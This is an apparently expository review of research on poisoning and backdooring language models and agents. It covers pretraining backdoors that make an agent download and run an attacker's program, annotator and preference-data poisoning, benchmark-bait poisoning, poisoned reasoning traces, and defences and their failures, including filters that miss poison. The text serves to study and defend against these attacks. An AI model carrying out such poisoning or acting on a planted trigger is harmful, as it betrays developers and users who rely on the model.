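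Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which someone who can only post web pages could not do. Souly and colleagues did not show that their own pretraining backdoors could survive realistic post-training.

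### An agent that runs an attacker's command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, traced a backdoor from pretraining through to a finished agent, a language model that can act on a computer as well as write text. This agent turned a user's request into a terminal command. The backdoor was meant to make it issue a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could replace that program at any time without further access to the model.

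Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens of web text with a poison rate of 0.1%. All later training used clean data. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on conversations, code and terminal commands, then preference training on safety, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks that a program could check. The simulated attacker knew nothing about these stages or the format of the requests the finished agent would receive.

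They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it, for instance on a web page. The other was an ordinary kind of text that the victim's own work supplies, namely file paths that mention a particular company. For each kind, Hu and colleagues wrote about 1,000 new requests containing the trigger, gave the agent 32 tries at each and counted a request as a success for the attacker if at least one try included his command. These are the averages over three models of each size, after all the post-training:

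| Model size | Ordinary trigger, at least one success in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least one success in 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting 32 tries makes sense from the attacker's point of view, because many users may run the agent many times and he needs to succeed only once. The single-try figures better describe the risk that a user takes with one request. The two also show how uneven the rare trigger was. If its successes at 4 billion weights had been spread evenly over the requests, the share with at least one success would have been about

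$$1-(1-0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%.$$

The actual share was 10.5%, so the agent issued the command repeatedly for a small group of requests and never for most of the others.

The ordinary trigger worked about as well with file paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4-billion-weight agent's rate was 92.0% for new paths and 92.2% for familiar ones. The agent had evidently learned to respond to the company's name in a path rather than to particular paths. Hu and colleagues also tried another way of writing the poisoned documents, but it was far less effective. The final rates for the 4-billion-weight agent were then 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one.

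Clean models never issued the attacker's command. Poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of tries when the researchers removed the rare trigger from the test requests, and never on a standard set of terminal tasks. At 4 billion weights, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, they produced exactly the expected terminal command on 11.5% of test tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. None of these scores would have made a developer suspicious. Judging by these scores, though, the agents were weak by current standards, even allowing for tasks that more than one command can solve.

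Testing the model before fine-tuning would also have been misleading. After pretraining, the ordinary trigger worked on an average of 30.2% of requests across three runs at 4 billion weights, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. After clean supervised fine-tuning, the average rose to 92.0%. Hu and colleagues think the model already associated the trigger with the command but had to learn how to respond to requests before it could act on the association. Preference training and reinforcement learning then barely changed the rate for this trigger.

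The rise with model size is clear for the ordinary trigger. More clean data cannot explain it, because models of all three sizes trained on the same amounts of text and poison. For the rare trigger, results varied so much between runs that the ranges for neighbouring sizes overlap. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training.

### Count against rate

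Hu and colleagues' main experiment used 100 million tokens of poison (0.1% of 100 billion), about 240 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also trained 4-billion-weight models with less poison and the rare trigger, one at each rate. In 32 tries, the final agent issued the command on 20.0% of requests at a poison rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%.

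The last of these rates corresponds to 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the 2025 experiment, although Hu and colleagues divided it among 2,500 shorter documents. The attack succeeded on about 1.4% of requests and only 0.07% of single tries, so the backdoor was still present but very weak. In five runs with only 250 documents and different sizes and triggers, the finished agents never issued the command.

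This does not contradict Souly and colleagues, whose main claim is that the necessary number does not grow with the dataset. The number itself can differ between behaviours, and an exact command that has to survive three stages of clean training is presumably harder to implant than gibberish measured straight after pretraining. The experiments differ in almost everything else as well:

| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
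|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
| Pretraining text | Grows with the model, up to 260 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens for every size in the main experiment |
| Triggered behaviour | Gibberish | One particular command |
| When they measured it | During and after pretraining | After each stage, up to the finished agent |
| What 250 documents did | Created a backdoor at every size | Had no effect on the finished agent |

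To find out whether count or rate matters for the agent, one would have to keep the number of documents fixed and vary the clean text, as Souly and colleagues did. Hu and colleagues' additional runs include something close to this. They put 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare trigger into datasets of three sizes, one for each size of model:

| Model size | Pretraining text | Poison rate | Requests with at least one success in 32 tries |
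|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The three results should be similar if only the count mattered, and should fall from top to bottom if only the rate mattered. The results fit neither pattern, but chance could explain much of the difference between them, since three 4-billion-weight models trained in the same way at a rate of 0.1% ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. Hu and colleagues have good evidence that pretraining poison can survive clean post-training, but little evidence about how much poison a larger dataset would require.

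Souly and colleagues make a strong case that an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the dataset, but only up to 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens. The most capable models can be far larger and train on trillions of tokens. If the number stays constant, the gibberish backdoor would still take 250 documents in a dataset of 10 trillion tokens. If the attacker instead needed the same 0.0035% share as in the smallest model's training data, the backdoor would take about 208,000 documents of the same length. The results from 600 million to 13 billion weights clearly favour the smaller number, but a 10-trillion-token dataset is nearly 40 times larger than any they tested.

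Both teams also put the poison directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get pages collected and past the developer's filters. Zhang and colleagues think a filter for text with high perplexity might catch the gibberish documents, but false claims in plain English would probably get through. An attacker might therefore have to publish many more than 250 documents for 250 to reach the model.

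Frontier developers' post-training differs too. Hu and colleagues point out that many developers now train on selected high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and that nobody knows how this affects poison. Larger models might retain backdoors better, as they did in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but Zhang and colleagues found that size clearly mattered for only one of their attacks, which made models repeat their instructions. They propose that developers plant harmless backdoors at different rates in their large training runs and check which ones survive. This would measure persistence under real conditions, which outside researchers can't afford to reproduce.

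### Looking for a backdoor in the model's activations

A developer who cannot be sure her text was clean can examine the finished model instead. For example, she can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers it calculates internally while processing a prompt) as input. TrojAI's evaluators did this successfully, but only for triggers they already knew.

More recent research has the same limitation. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites several analyses of Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers deliberately included backdoors that switch the output language. One analysis broke the activations into many features and found that some of them identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Finding those features requires triggered prompts, so the method can confirm a known backdoor but would not by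 itself uncover an unknown one.

Another of these analyses found that the trigger mostly activates components the model already uses to choose its output language. This makes the triggered behaviour harder to remove, because deleting those components might also damage the model's normal ability to write in French or German. The damage may be small, however. In a different experiment that Bouger and colleagues cite, disabling about 3% of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, was enough to suppress a triggered behaviour.

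### Reconstructing a trigger made of words

Trigger reconstruction is more difficult for text than for images. A search can change a pixel gradually by following the slope of the network's error, but there is nothing halfway between two words. Trying every sequence is infeasible, since even three tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 can form more than $10^{15}$ sequences. Souly and colleagues describe two ways around these problems. Some methods train a second model to generate likely triggers. Others gradually adjust a weighted mixture of words, then look for real words that match.

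BAIT, which won TrojAI's round for large language models, avoids the problem by searching for the attacker's fixed output instead. But a backdoor that writes different gibberish each time has no fixed output to find. The agent's malicious command is a fixed string, so the method might work better there, but Hu and colleagues did not test a detector on their models. Their ordinary trigger is also a whole family of file paths, so a search for the trigger could at best recover one member, and the developer would still have to work out what the others have in common.

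A developer can also screen prompts for unusual strings while the model is in use. According to Souly and colleagues, this may cause false alarms because ordinary text contains many unusual strings, and a file path that belongs in the user's request would not stand out.

### Unlearning one backdoor to remove others

It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. Bouger and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to ignore one trigger also stops responding to others. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families, and gave them backdoors of four types: switching the language, making the text positive or negative, writing a fixed sentence, and changing to capital or lower-case letters. Each type had two backdoors, and each trigger was three uncommon words.

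To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text, with the trigger inserted into 1% of the examples. They left the text after the trigger unchanged, so the model learned to continue as if the trigger were not there. This took only about 200 triggered examples. The same training without triggers left the backdoors intact, so the triggered examples were necessary.

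Unlearning one trigger often weakened others. In the larger Llama model, removing the backdoor for German, capital letters or lower-case letters also removed the one for French. Benchmark scores stayed within about a point of those from training on clean text. But fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived. In the larger Llama model, their triggers still worked almost every time after Bouger and colleagues had removed backdoors of other types.

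To explain the difference, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activations of every component of the model. For a trigger $b$, they compared the changes $d_{b'}^{(\ell)}$ from removing some other backdoor $b'$ with the changes $d_b^{(\ell)}$ from removing $b$ itself, both on prompts that contained trigger $b$:

$$\text{distance} = \sum_{\ell} \left| d_{b'}^{(\ell)} - d_b^{(\ell)} \right|.$$

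The sum runs over all components $\ell$. When this distance was small, removing $b'$ usually disabled $b$ as well. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining attack success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 for Gaperon. The measure helps explain the results, but a developer could not use it on an unknown backdoor because calculating it requires the trigger.

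Bouger and colleagues propose a kind of vaccination in which the developer plants backdoors and then removes them, hoping to remove an attacker's backdoors too. Their best evidence comes from Gaperon, a model whose language backdoors were planted during its original pretraining. They later added a backdoor that made the model produce lower-case text, and removing it also weakened the language backdoors.

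The method has not yet been tested on a very different kind of trigger. All the main triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any odd group of three words. When Bouger and colleagues replaced one trigger with a row of emoji, unlearning the French trigger had little effect on the emoji one, although unlearning the emoji trigger did weaken the French one. The agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues looks especially hard to remove, because its command is a fixed string, much like the sentences that resisted removal, and its more effective trigger is an ordinary file path. The developer also couldn't directly check whether the vaccination had worked, since she wouldn't know which trigger to test.

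### Controlling what the agent can do

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control the agent's actions than to guarantee clean data. Whatever the trigger is, the agent has to issue the malicious command before it can do any damage. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, screen its commands, or require a person to approve risky ones. These measures suit a backdoor that makes the agent issue a command to download and run an unknown program. They would be less useful against a coding agent that inserts a subtle security flaw into each program it edits, since every command could look like normal work. Hu and colleagues do not know whether poisoned pretraining data could implant such behaviour as durably as a fixed command.

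## Poisoned work from annotators and suppliers of fine-tuning data

A dishonest annotator or data supplier submits work that the developer has asked for and intends to train on, whereas someone who plants false pages on the web has to hope that a crawler collects them. Fine-tuning datasets are also far smaller than pretraining corpora, so a few hundred poisoned items can be a noticeable share.

Annotators shape a chatbot in two ways. They write example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and they choose between pairs of answers that the model has written. Developers often use these choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, divide into four stages. The developer first fine-tunes the model on example conversations. The model then writes two answers to each prompt, and an annotator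 picks the better one by some criterion, such as harmlessness. In the third stage, the developer trains a reward model, a second network that gives an answer $x$ to a prompt $p$ a score $r(p,x)$. Training minimises

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(p,\,x_{\text{rejected}})-r(p,\,x_{\text{chosen}})}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. It is 50% if the two answers have equal scores and about 88% if the chosen one scores two points higher. In the last stage, the main model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the main model to score higher without changing too much from its starting version. Nobody has to read these new answers, so the main model can learn whatever mistakes the reward model learned from the annotators.

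### What quality checks can and cannot see

Developers usually check annotators by giving some items to several people and measuring how often they agree, and by mixing in seeded questions whose correct answers are already known. Both checks catch lazy annotators. Someone who picks at random between two answers has about a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 of 20 seeded questions right. The checks also catch annotators who always pick the first answer or consistently prefer harmful answers.

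Occasional false choices are harder to see because honest annotators often disagree. Suppose two honest people agree on 70% of items. Someone who reverses a random 10% of his choices will agree with an honest colleague on

$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 66\%$$

of them. On 200 shared items, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points, so the developer could easily put the difference down to chance.

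A backdoor can escape both checks. An annotator who reverses his choices only when the prompt contains his trigger will answer the seeded questions correctly, since none of them will contain it. Measuring agreement helps only if somebody else rates the triggered prompts. In the public Anthropic dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, whoever wrote a prompt also ranked its two answers. Rando and Tramèr point out that a developer could give these jobs to different people. An honest colleague would then rank the answers to a dishonest annotator's prompts, and the trigger would not become linked to harmful answers.

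### Half a percent for the reward model, five percent for the chatbot

Rando and Tramèr wanted a trigger that would make a chatbot comply with any harmful request. They simulated a dishonest annotator by adding the trigger to some prompts in the dataset and swapping the chosen and rejected answers. They then trained reward models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights and measured how often each gave the safer of two answers the higher score:

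| Poison rate | 7 billion weights, no trigger | 7 billion weights, trigger | 13 billion weights, no trigger | 13 billion weights, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned (212 comparisons), the reward models preferred the harmful answer more often than not when the trigger was present. At 5%, the trigger almost exactly reversed their judgement. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed even at 10%. Six other triggers worked about as well, including one only a single token long.

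The finished chatbots were much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr gave them 224 test prompts with and without the trigger and had a clean reward model score the answers. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, at both model sizes. That is roughly 2,100 comparisons, or all the work of one annotator in twenty if every annotator does the same amount. Rando and Tramèr think this may be impractical for a real attacker.

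The two thresholds differ because the annotator has less direct influence in the last stage. His labels train the reward model to prefer one existing answer over another, but he doesn't control what the chatbot writes during reinforcement learning. The chatbot has to produce a harmful answer to a triggered prompt before the reward model can reward it, and a model already fine-tuned on harmless conversations rarely does. If it did so once in 100 tries, and gave one answer to each prompt, it would receive the false reward about twice with 212 triggered prompts and about 21 times with 2,100. More poison also strengthens the reward model's wrong preference, so each harmful answer receives a larger reward. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF may also resist poison because it already has to cope with disagreement among honest annotators.

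The attack can also succeed below the 5% threshold. At a poison rate of 3%, it worked when Rando and Tramèr ran reinforcement learning twice over the prompts, although the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. It also worked at that rate when they poisoned only prompts about murder, but then it had little effect on other harmful subjects. They conclude that the rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts used in training. This is weak evidence against the near-constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found for fine-tuning, because Rando and Tramèr repeated the same prompts instead of varying the amount of clean data.

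They also assumed that the developer does not look for false labels and reuses the annotators' prompts in the last stage. If she uses fresh prompts, the trigger may never appear during reinforcement learning. She could also search for strings that are common in the prompts but rare in ordinary text. Looking for harmful content would not help, since annotators are supposed to write harmful prompts so that the model learns to refuse them.

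### Training on the choices directly

Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves. For a prompt with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises $-\ln\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and

$$z = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right].$$

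Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability before this training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is held to its starting point. The chatbot doesn't have to generate the harmful answer during training, because the training pair already contains it. This may be why less poison has been enough in some experiments. *SAFER* (2025), which searches reward models for features related to safety, cites earlier research in which poisoning 0.5% of the preferences created harmful backdoors under DPO. In other research it cites, flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model.

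*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses the effect of flipped labels in a simplified model where an answer's log-probability is linear in the weights, apart from a normalising term. Let $d$ be the difference between the features of the two answers. A correct label contributes $-\beta\sigma(-z)d$ to the gradient and a flipped one contributes $\beta\sigma(z)d$. Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, flipping the label changes the gradient by $\beta d$, whatever the current weights are. The effects of several flips therefore add up, which makes them much easier to calculate than in a real chatbot. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) shows that an attacker can sometimes produce the same reward model with fewer flips than an obvious attack would use, so measured thresholds may overstate the amount of poison needed.

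### PoisonBench and later results

In the broadest comparison of models, *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 22 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights on poisoned preferences. In one attack, they rewrote the chosen answers in 3% of the pairs so that a model would mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when the trigger was present. An annotator who only picks between answers couldn't rewrite them, so this attack better describes a dishonest supplier of preference data. They measured attack success as the increase, compared with a clean model, in the share of answers mentioning the subject.

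The average over the four subjects ranged from 0.67 percentage points for the model Yi-1.5-9b to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion weights to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. In Llama-2, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion weights to 12 at 13 billion. Without the trigger, most models mentioned the subjects about as often as clean ones did. Llama-2-13b was an exception, with a difference of 16 points for Starbucks, which a developer might have noticed.

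A model that scores low in this comparison may still be vulnerable. With the standard trigger, an ordinary short question, Llama-3-8b mentioned Tesla only 5.6 points more often than the clean model. The increase was 85 to 97 points with three other triggers that looked out of place in the conversation, though these are presumably also easier for a developer to spot.

Fu and colleagues' second attack swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 5% of the pairs to make models worse in one respect when the trigger was present. Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points on a 100-point scale, but honesty scores fell by no more than 12. When the trigger was a statement of the current year, models trained to misbehave for two particular years also misbehaved for later years that were not in the training data, but behaved normally for earlier years. A developer who tested only the exact triggers in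 the poisoned data would therefore underestimate the problem.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate $r$ and found that the logarithm of the frequency $f$ with which a model mentions the subject rises roughly in a straight line. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, the fit is

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41,$$

so each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. They take this as evidence that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, but the formula suggests otherwise. At a rate of 0.1%, it gives a frequency of 0.07%, compared with 0.06% for no poison at all. It also breaks down at higher rates. The corresponding fit for Trump predicts that the same model would mention him in 189% of its answers at a rate of 3%.

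Training methods designed for unreliable labels helped little. In a test on Llama-2-7b, quality dropped by an average of 30.0 points with ordinary DPO and 28.6 with rDPO, a variant meant to tolerate noisy preferences. The best of the five methods, IPO, reduced the drop to 22.7. Random errors partly cancel out, whereas an attacker's false labels all teach the same association. *TPO* (2026) proposes another robust method and tests it with 10% to 40% of the preference pairs flipped, which is far more than a backdoor seems to need. The test measures average accuracy.

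Newer experiments suggest that preference poisoning is less reliable than the strongest PoisonBench results imply. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, adapted the PoisonBench procedure to make models write negatively about AI when prompted about it. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the attack worked on 30% of new prompts for a model with 2.8 billion weights and on 7% for one with 7 billion. After training, both models gave the poisoned answer a higher probability than the alternative in about 99% of the training pairs, but they seldom wrote such answers themselves. Rando and Tramèr's chatbots behaved similarly at low poison rates.

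Ordinary users can also act as annotators if a company trains on their feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how a single user could insert false information into a model by voting its answers up or down. In a version that used DPO with 10% of 2,000 preference pairs poisoned, the model picked the planted answer in about 11% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in about 5% of open-ended ones, while its score on a short general-knowledge test did not change significantly. The effect is modest, but these users don't need to work for the developer or have access to its dataset.

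### A benchmark that rewards the poison

In most poisoning attacks, the attacker tries not to lower the model's test score. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues go further and use poisoned data that raises it. Developers compete on public benchmarks and often look for training data that will improve their scores. An attacker can therefore give them a reason to use poisoned data by publishing a benchmark with its own training set, or a separate dataset advertised as improving scores. Wu and colleagues call this attack BenchDoor.

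They tested it by fine-tuning two small models, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights and Gemma 3 with 4 billion, on three tasks. The first was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, where the trigger was a change in the formatting of the answer options and made the model choose the first one. The second was to classify tweets as positive, neutral or negative, and the backdoor made the model call any text about AI negative. In the third, FalseReject, models should answer harmless questions on sensitive subjects. The backdoor made them refuse requests for help with preventing self-harm or reducing the risks of drug use. These are the results when the training data was poisoned but the benchmark's test questions were not:

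| Task | Poison rate | Model | Score before | Score after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5% | Qwen | 61.3% | 63.6% | 95.8% |
| MMLU | 5% | Gemma | 55.5% | 59.1% | 100% |
| Tweets | 10% | Qwen | 56.5% | 73.8% | 99.7% |
| Tweets | 10% | Gemma | 52.0% | 72.6% | 100% |
| FalseReject | 2% | Qwen | 53.0% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| FalseReject | 2% | Gemma | 50.2% | 86.6% | 99.7% |

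These scores rose because of the unpoisoned 90% to 98% of the data, and the gain shrank as Wu and colleagues increased the poison rate. A developer who could compare the data with a clean version would probably prefer the clean one, but she has only the supplier's version and sees her score go up.

The score is even less informative if the supplier also controls the test. Some developers train on test questions, by accident or on purpose, and in their second group of experiments Wu and colleagues poisoned those questions. The benchmark then counted many of the backdoor's wrong answers as correct. Models trained directly on the MMLU or tweet test scored between 99% and 100%. Rewriting the questions and deleting any that still closely resembled the originals did not remove the backdoor, which worked at least 90% of the time.

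In the last arrangement, the training and test questions were separate, but the supplier had worded the instructions in both so that they revealed the right answer. Scores on MMLU and the tweets again exceeded 99%, but the models had mostly learned to use the hint. A developer can detect the inflated score by also testing on a benchmark from someone unconnected with the supplier, though this would not necessarily reveal the backdoor.

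In all 30 combinations of task, model and arrangement, the score rose and the attack success rate ranged from 82% to 100%. Wu and colleagues ran each combination only once and did not test whether real developers would adopt such data.

### Filters that looked at the wrong end

Wu and colleagues tried two common filters on the poisoned data. The first measures the perplexity of each input and discards the least fluent, because triggers are expected to make text look odd. But the poisoned inputs were more fluent than the clean ones, with a median perplexity of 20.7 against 24.7 on MMLU and 59 against 233 on the tweets. When set to discard at most 5% of clean examples, the filter caught 2.8% of the MMLU poison and none of the poison in the other datasets.

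The second filter trains a model on the suspect data, then discards the examples with the highest loss, whose answers the model predicts least well. The backdoor was easy to learn, so the poisoned examples had unusually low losses. The filter's AUC was 0.029 on MMLU and 0.000 on the other two tasks. An AUC of zero means that every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one. Wu and colleagues remark that discarding the examples with the lowest loss might therefore help. Reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.971 on MMLU and 1.000 on the other two tasks.

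These figures probably overstate how well a reversed filter works. A language model wrote the poisoned texts about AI, and such texts are more fluent than real tweets. A model can also easily predict a refusal or a constant label after seeing many copies, but many honest examples are easy to predict too, so a developer who deleted everything with a low loss might lose much of her simplest and most useful data. It would be safer to have a person look at the examples at both ends of the ranking and check whether those with very low losses share a topic, format or answer.

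### Poison in the reasoning

Checking the final answers in fine-tuning data does not always reveal poisoning. Many developers fine-tune on public collections of worked solutions to teach a model to reason step by step. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered only the reasoning in about 1% of such examples and kept the questions and the correct final answers. The trained models then showed the intended bias, such as recommending a product, on subjects absent from the training questions. The researchers report success rates above 70% and gains of 10–15% on three reasoning benchmarks.

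As with BenchDoor, the gain gives developers a reason to use the data. To find the poison, a person would have to read the reasoning itself, which can run to thousands of tokens per example. Filtering by perplexity did not work. Language models that checked the reasoning for consistency found a useful share of the poison only when they also rejected many clean examples.

### Gradient filters and defensive poisoning

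Two defences from 2026 did much better on ordinary backdoors in supervised fine-tuning data. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examine how each example would change the model if the developer trained on it. Their program calculates the gradient for the layer that turns the model's internal values into words. This gradient is a large table of numbers, which the program breaks down into separate directions of change with strengths $s_1,\dots,s_k$. It keeps the 16 strongest and calculates

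$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j \ln q_j, \qquad q_j = \frac{s_j}{\sum_l s_l}.$$

$H$ is 0 if the whole change lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all directions. Zhao and colleagues found higher values for poisoned examples. They think a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while from a poisoned one the model must also learn a link between the trigger and an unrelated output. The program looks for a gap between the low and high values and discards the examples above it. Unlike the clustering methods for images, it scores each example separately, so it doesn't need a large group of poisoned examples to compare.

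*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a defense in which the developer leaves the attacker's examples in the data and plants four harmless backdoors of her own, each in 1% of the training examples. She hopes the model will handle all the backdoors, including the attacker's, in a similar way. She then fine-tunes the model on 128 clean examples, with and without her triggers, to teach it to answer normally in both cases. The idea resembles the vaccination that Bouger and colleagues propose.

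Both teams tested four kinds of trigger. The last column compares ordinary accuracy with that of the poisoned model before the defence:

| Defence | Model | Poison rate | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient filter (Zhao and colleagues) | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 10% | 49.8–99.5% | 0% | −1.7 to +1.2 points |
| Defensive poisoning (Kim and Lee) | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 20% | 83.5–96.3% | 0–0.9% | −3.7 to +9.2 points |
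| Defensive poisoning (Kim and Lee) | Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 20% | 48.6–87.6% | 0–0.5% | −5.5 to −1.4 points |

The figures for defensive poisoning are for a backdoor that makes the model rude. The drop in accuracy is larger when the defended models are compared with one that was never poisoned. Qwen3's accuracy was 90.4% after clean training, while its defended versions scored between 76.6% and 81.2%, although the attack had already caused much of that loss. After fine-tuning on the 128 clean examples alone, three of the four triggers still worked on Llama-2 at least 80% of the time.

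The gradient filter reduces accuracy less but discards clean data. On the WebQA question set, it found every poisoned example, but its F1 scores imply that 42% to 46% of the examples it discarded were clean. For every 100 poisoned examples removed, the developer would also lose about 80 clean ones. This may be acceptable for a large general dataset, but less so for a small collection of expert answers. Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, or at most about 83 minutes for 100,000 examples.

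The poison in these tests was also fairly conspicuous. Zhao and colleagues' attacks all added the same misleading link to the model's answer. The link has nothing to do with the question, which may be why the poisoned examples produce unusual gradients. A swapped preference or slightly biased reasoning might look much more like clean data. Kim and Lee's attacker poisoned a fifth of the dataset, far more than one annotator would normally control. Both defences also require the developer to have the training examples, either to calculate their gradients or to mix in her own.

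## Training shared among many participants' computers

In federated learning, the developer cannot filter the training examples, because she receives only the participants' model updates. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google uses federated learning for next-word suggestions in its keyboard Gboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and WeBank for predicting credit risk.

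Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the server picks $m$ of the $n$ participants at random, sends them the current model and combines the updates they return. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the server's calculation as

$$G_{\text{new}} = G + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(L_i - G),$$

where $G$ stands for the shared model's weights, $L_i$ for participant $i$'s weights after training, and $\eta$ sets how far the shared model moves. If $\eta = n/m$, the new model is simply the average of the participants' models. Common image and word-prediction tasks take up to 10,000 rounds, and developers often continue after releasing the model, so a dishonest participant has many chances to take part.

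Groups can divide the work of training a language model in several ways. Each participant may train a copy of a small adapter on one shard of the data, or run a few of the model's layers and pass the results to the next participant. In reinforcement learning, participants can generate attempts at problems, and the model then learns from these attempts. Some of these systems have no central server.

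### Averages that one participant can control

Suppose ten participants each send an update for one weight. Nine honest participants send 1 and a dishonest one sends −89. The mean is −8, so the dishonest participant has reversed the direction of the change and made it eight times as large. If he knows that the others will send 1, he can make the mean any number $v$ by sending $10v - 9$.

The median of the ten updates is still 1. A trimmed mean is also 1. To compute it, the server drops a fixed number of the largest and smallest values before averaging. If it drops one of each, eight updates of 1 remain. The server applies either rule separately to each of the network's millions of weights.

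Krum, another rule, compares whole updates. If the server expects at most $f$ of $n$ participants to be dishonest, it adds up the distances from each update to its $n-f-2$ closest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total. In the example, with $f=1$, each update of 1 has a total of 0 and the update of −89 has a total of 630. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several updates selected this way. Norm bounding keeps every update but shrinks any that exceeds a fixed size. With a limit of 2, the −89 becomes −2 and the mean is 0.7.

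The median and Krum work best if most participants are honest and the honest updates are similar. But developers use federated learning because people's data differ. Suppose six of ten honest participants never type a certain word and send 0 for a weight connected with it, while the other four type it often and send 5. The mean is 2 and the median is 0, so a model trained with the median might never learn the word.

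Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured this effect with a word-prediction model and no attacker. The model predicted 19.3% of words correctly when they averaged the updates and 16.2% when they took medians. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on CIFAR-10, with the images spread unevenly among 1,000 participants:

| Rule for combining updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% |
| Norm bounding | 86.6% |
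| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Krum does badly because it discards all but one participant's work. The other rules lose little or nothing on this task, so the objection that robust rules ruin a model trained on varied data applies to only some of them.

Encryption is a harder problem. An update can reveal a lot about the data used to compute it, so developers often use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. In a simplified version, two participants agree on a secret number, say 40. One adds it to an update of 3 and sends 43, and the other subtracts it from an update of 5 and sends −35. The server adds the two and gets the correct total, 8, but cannot recover the 3 or the 5.

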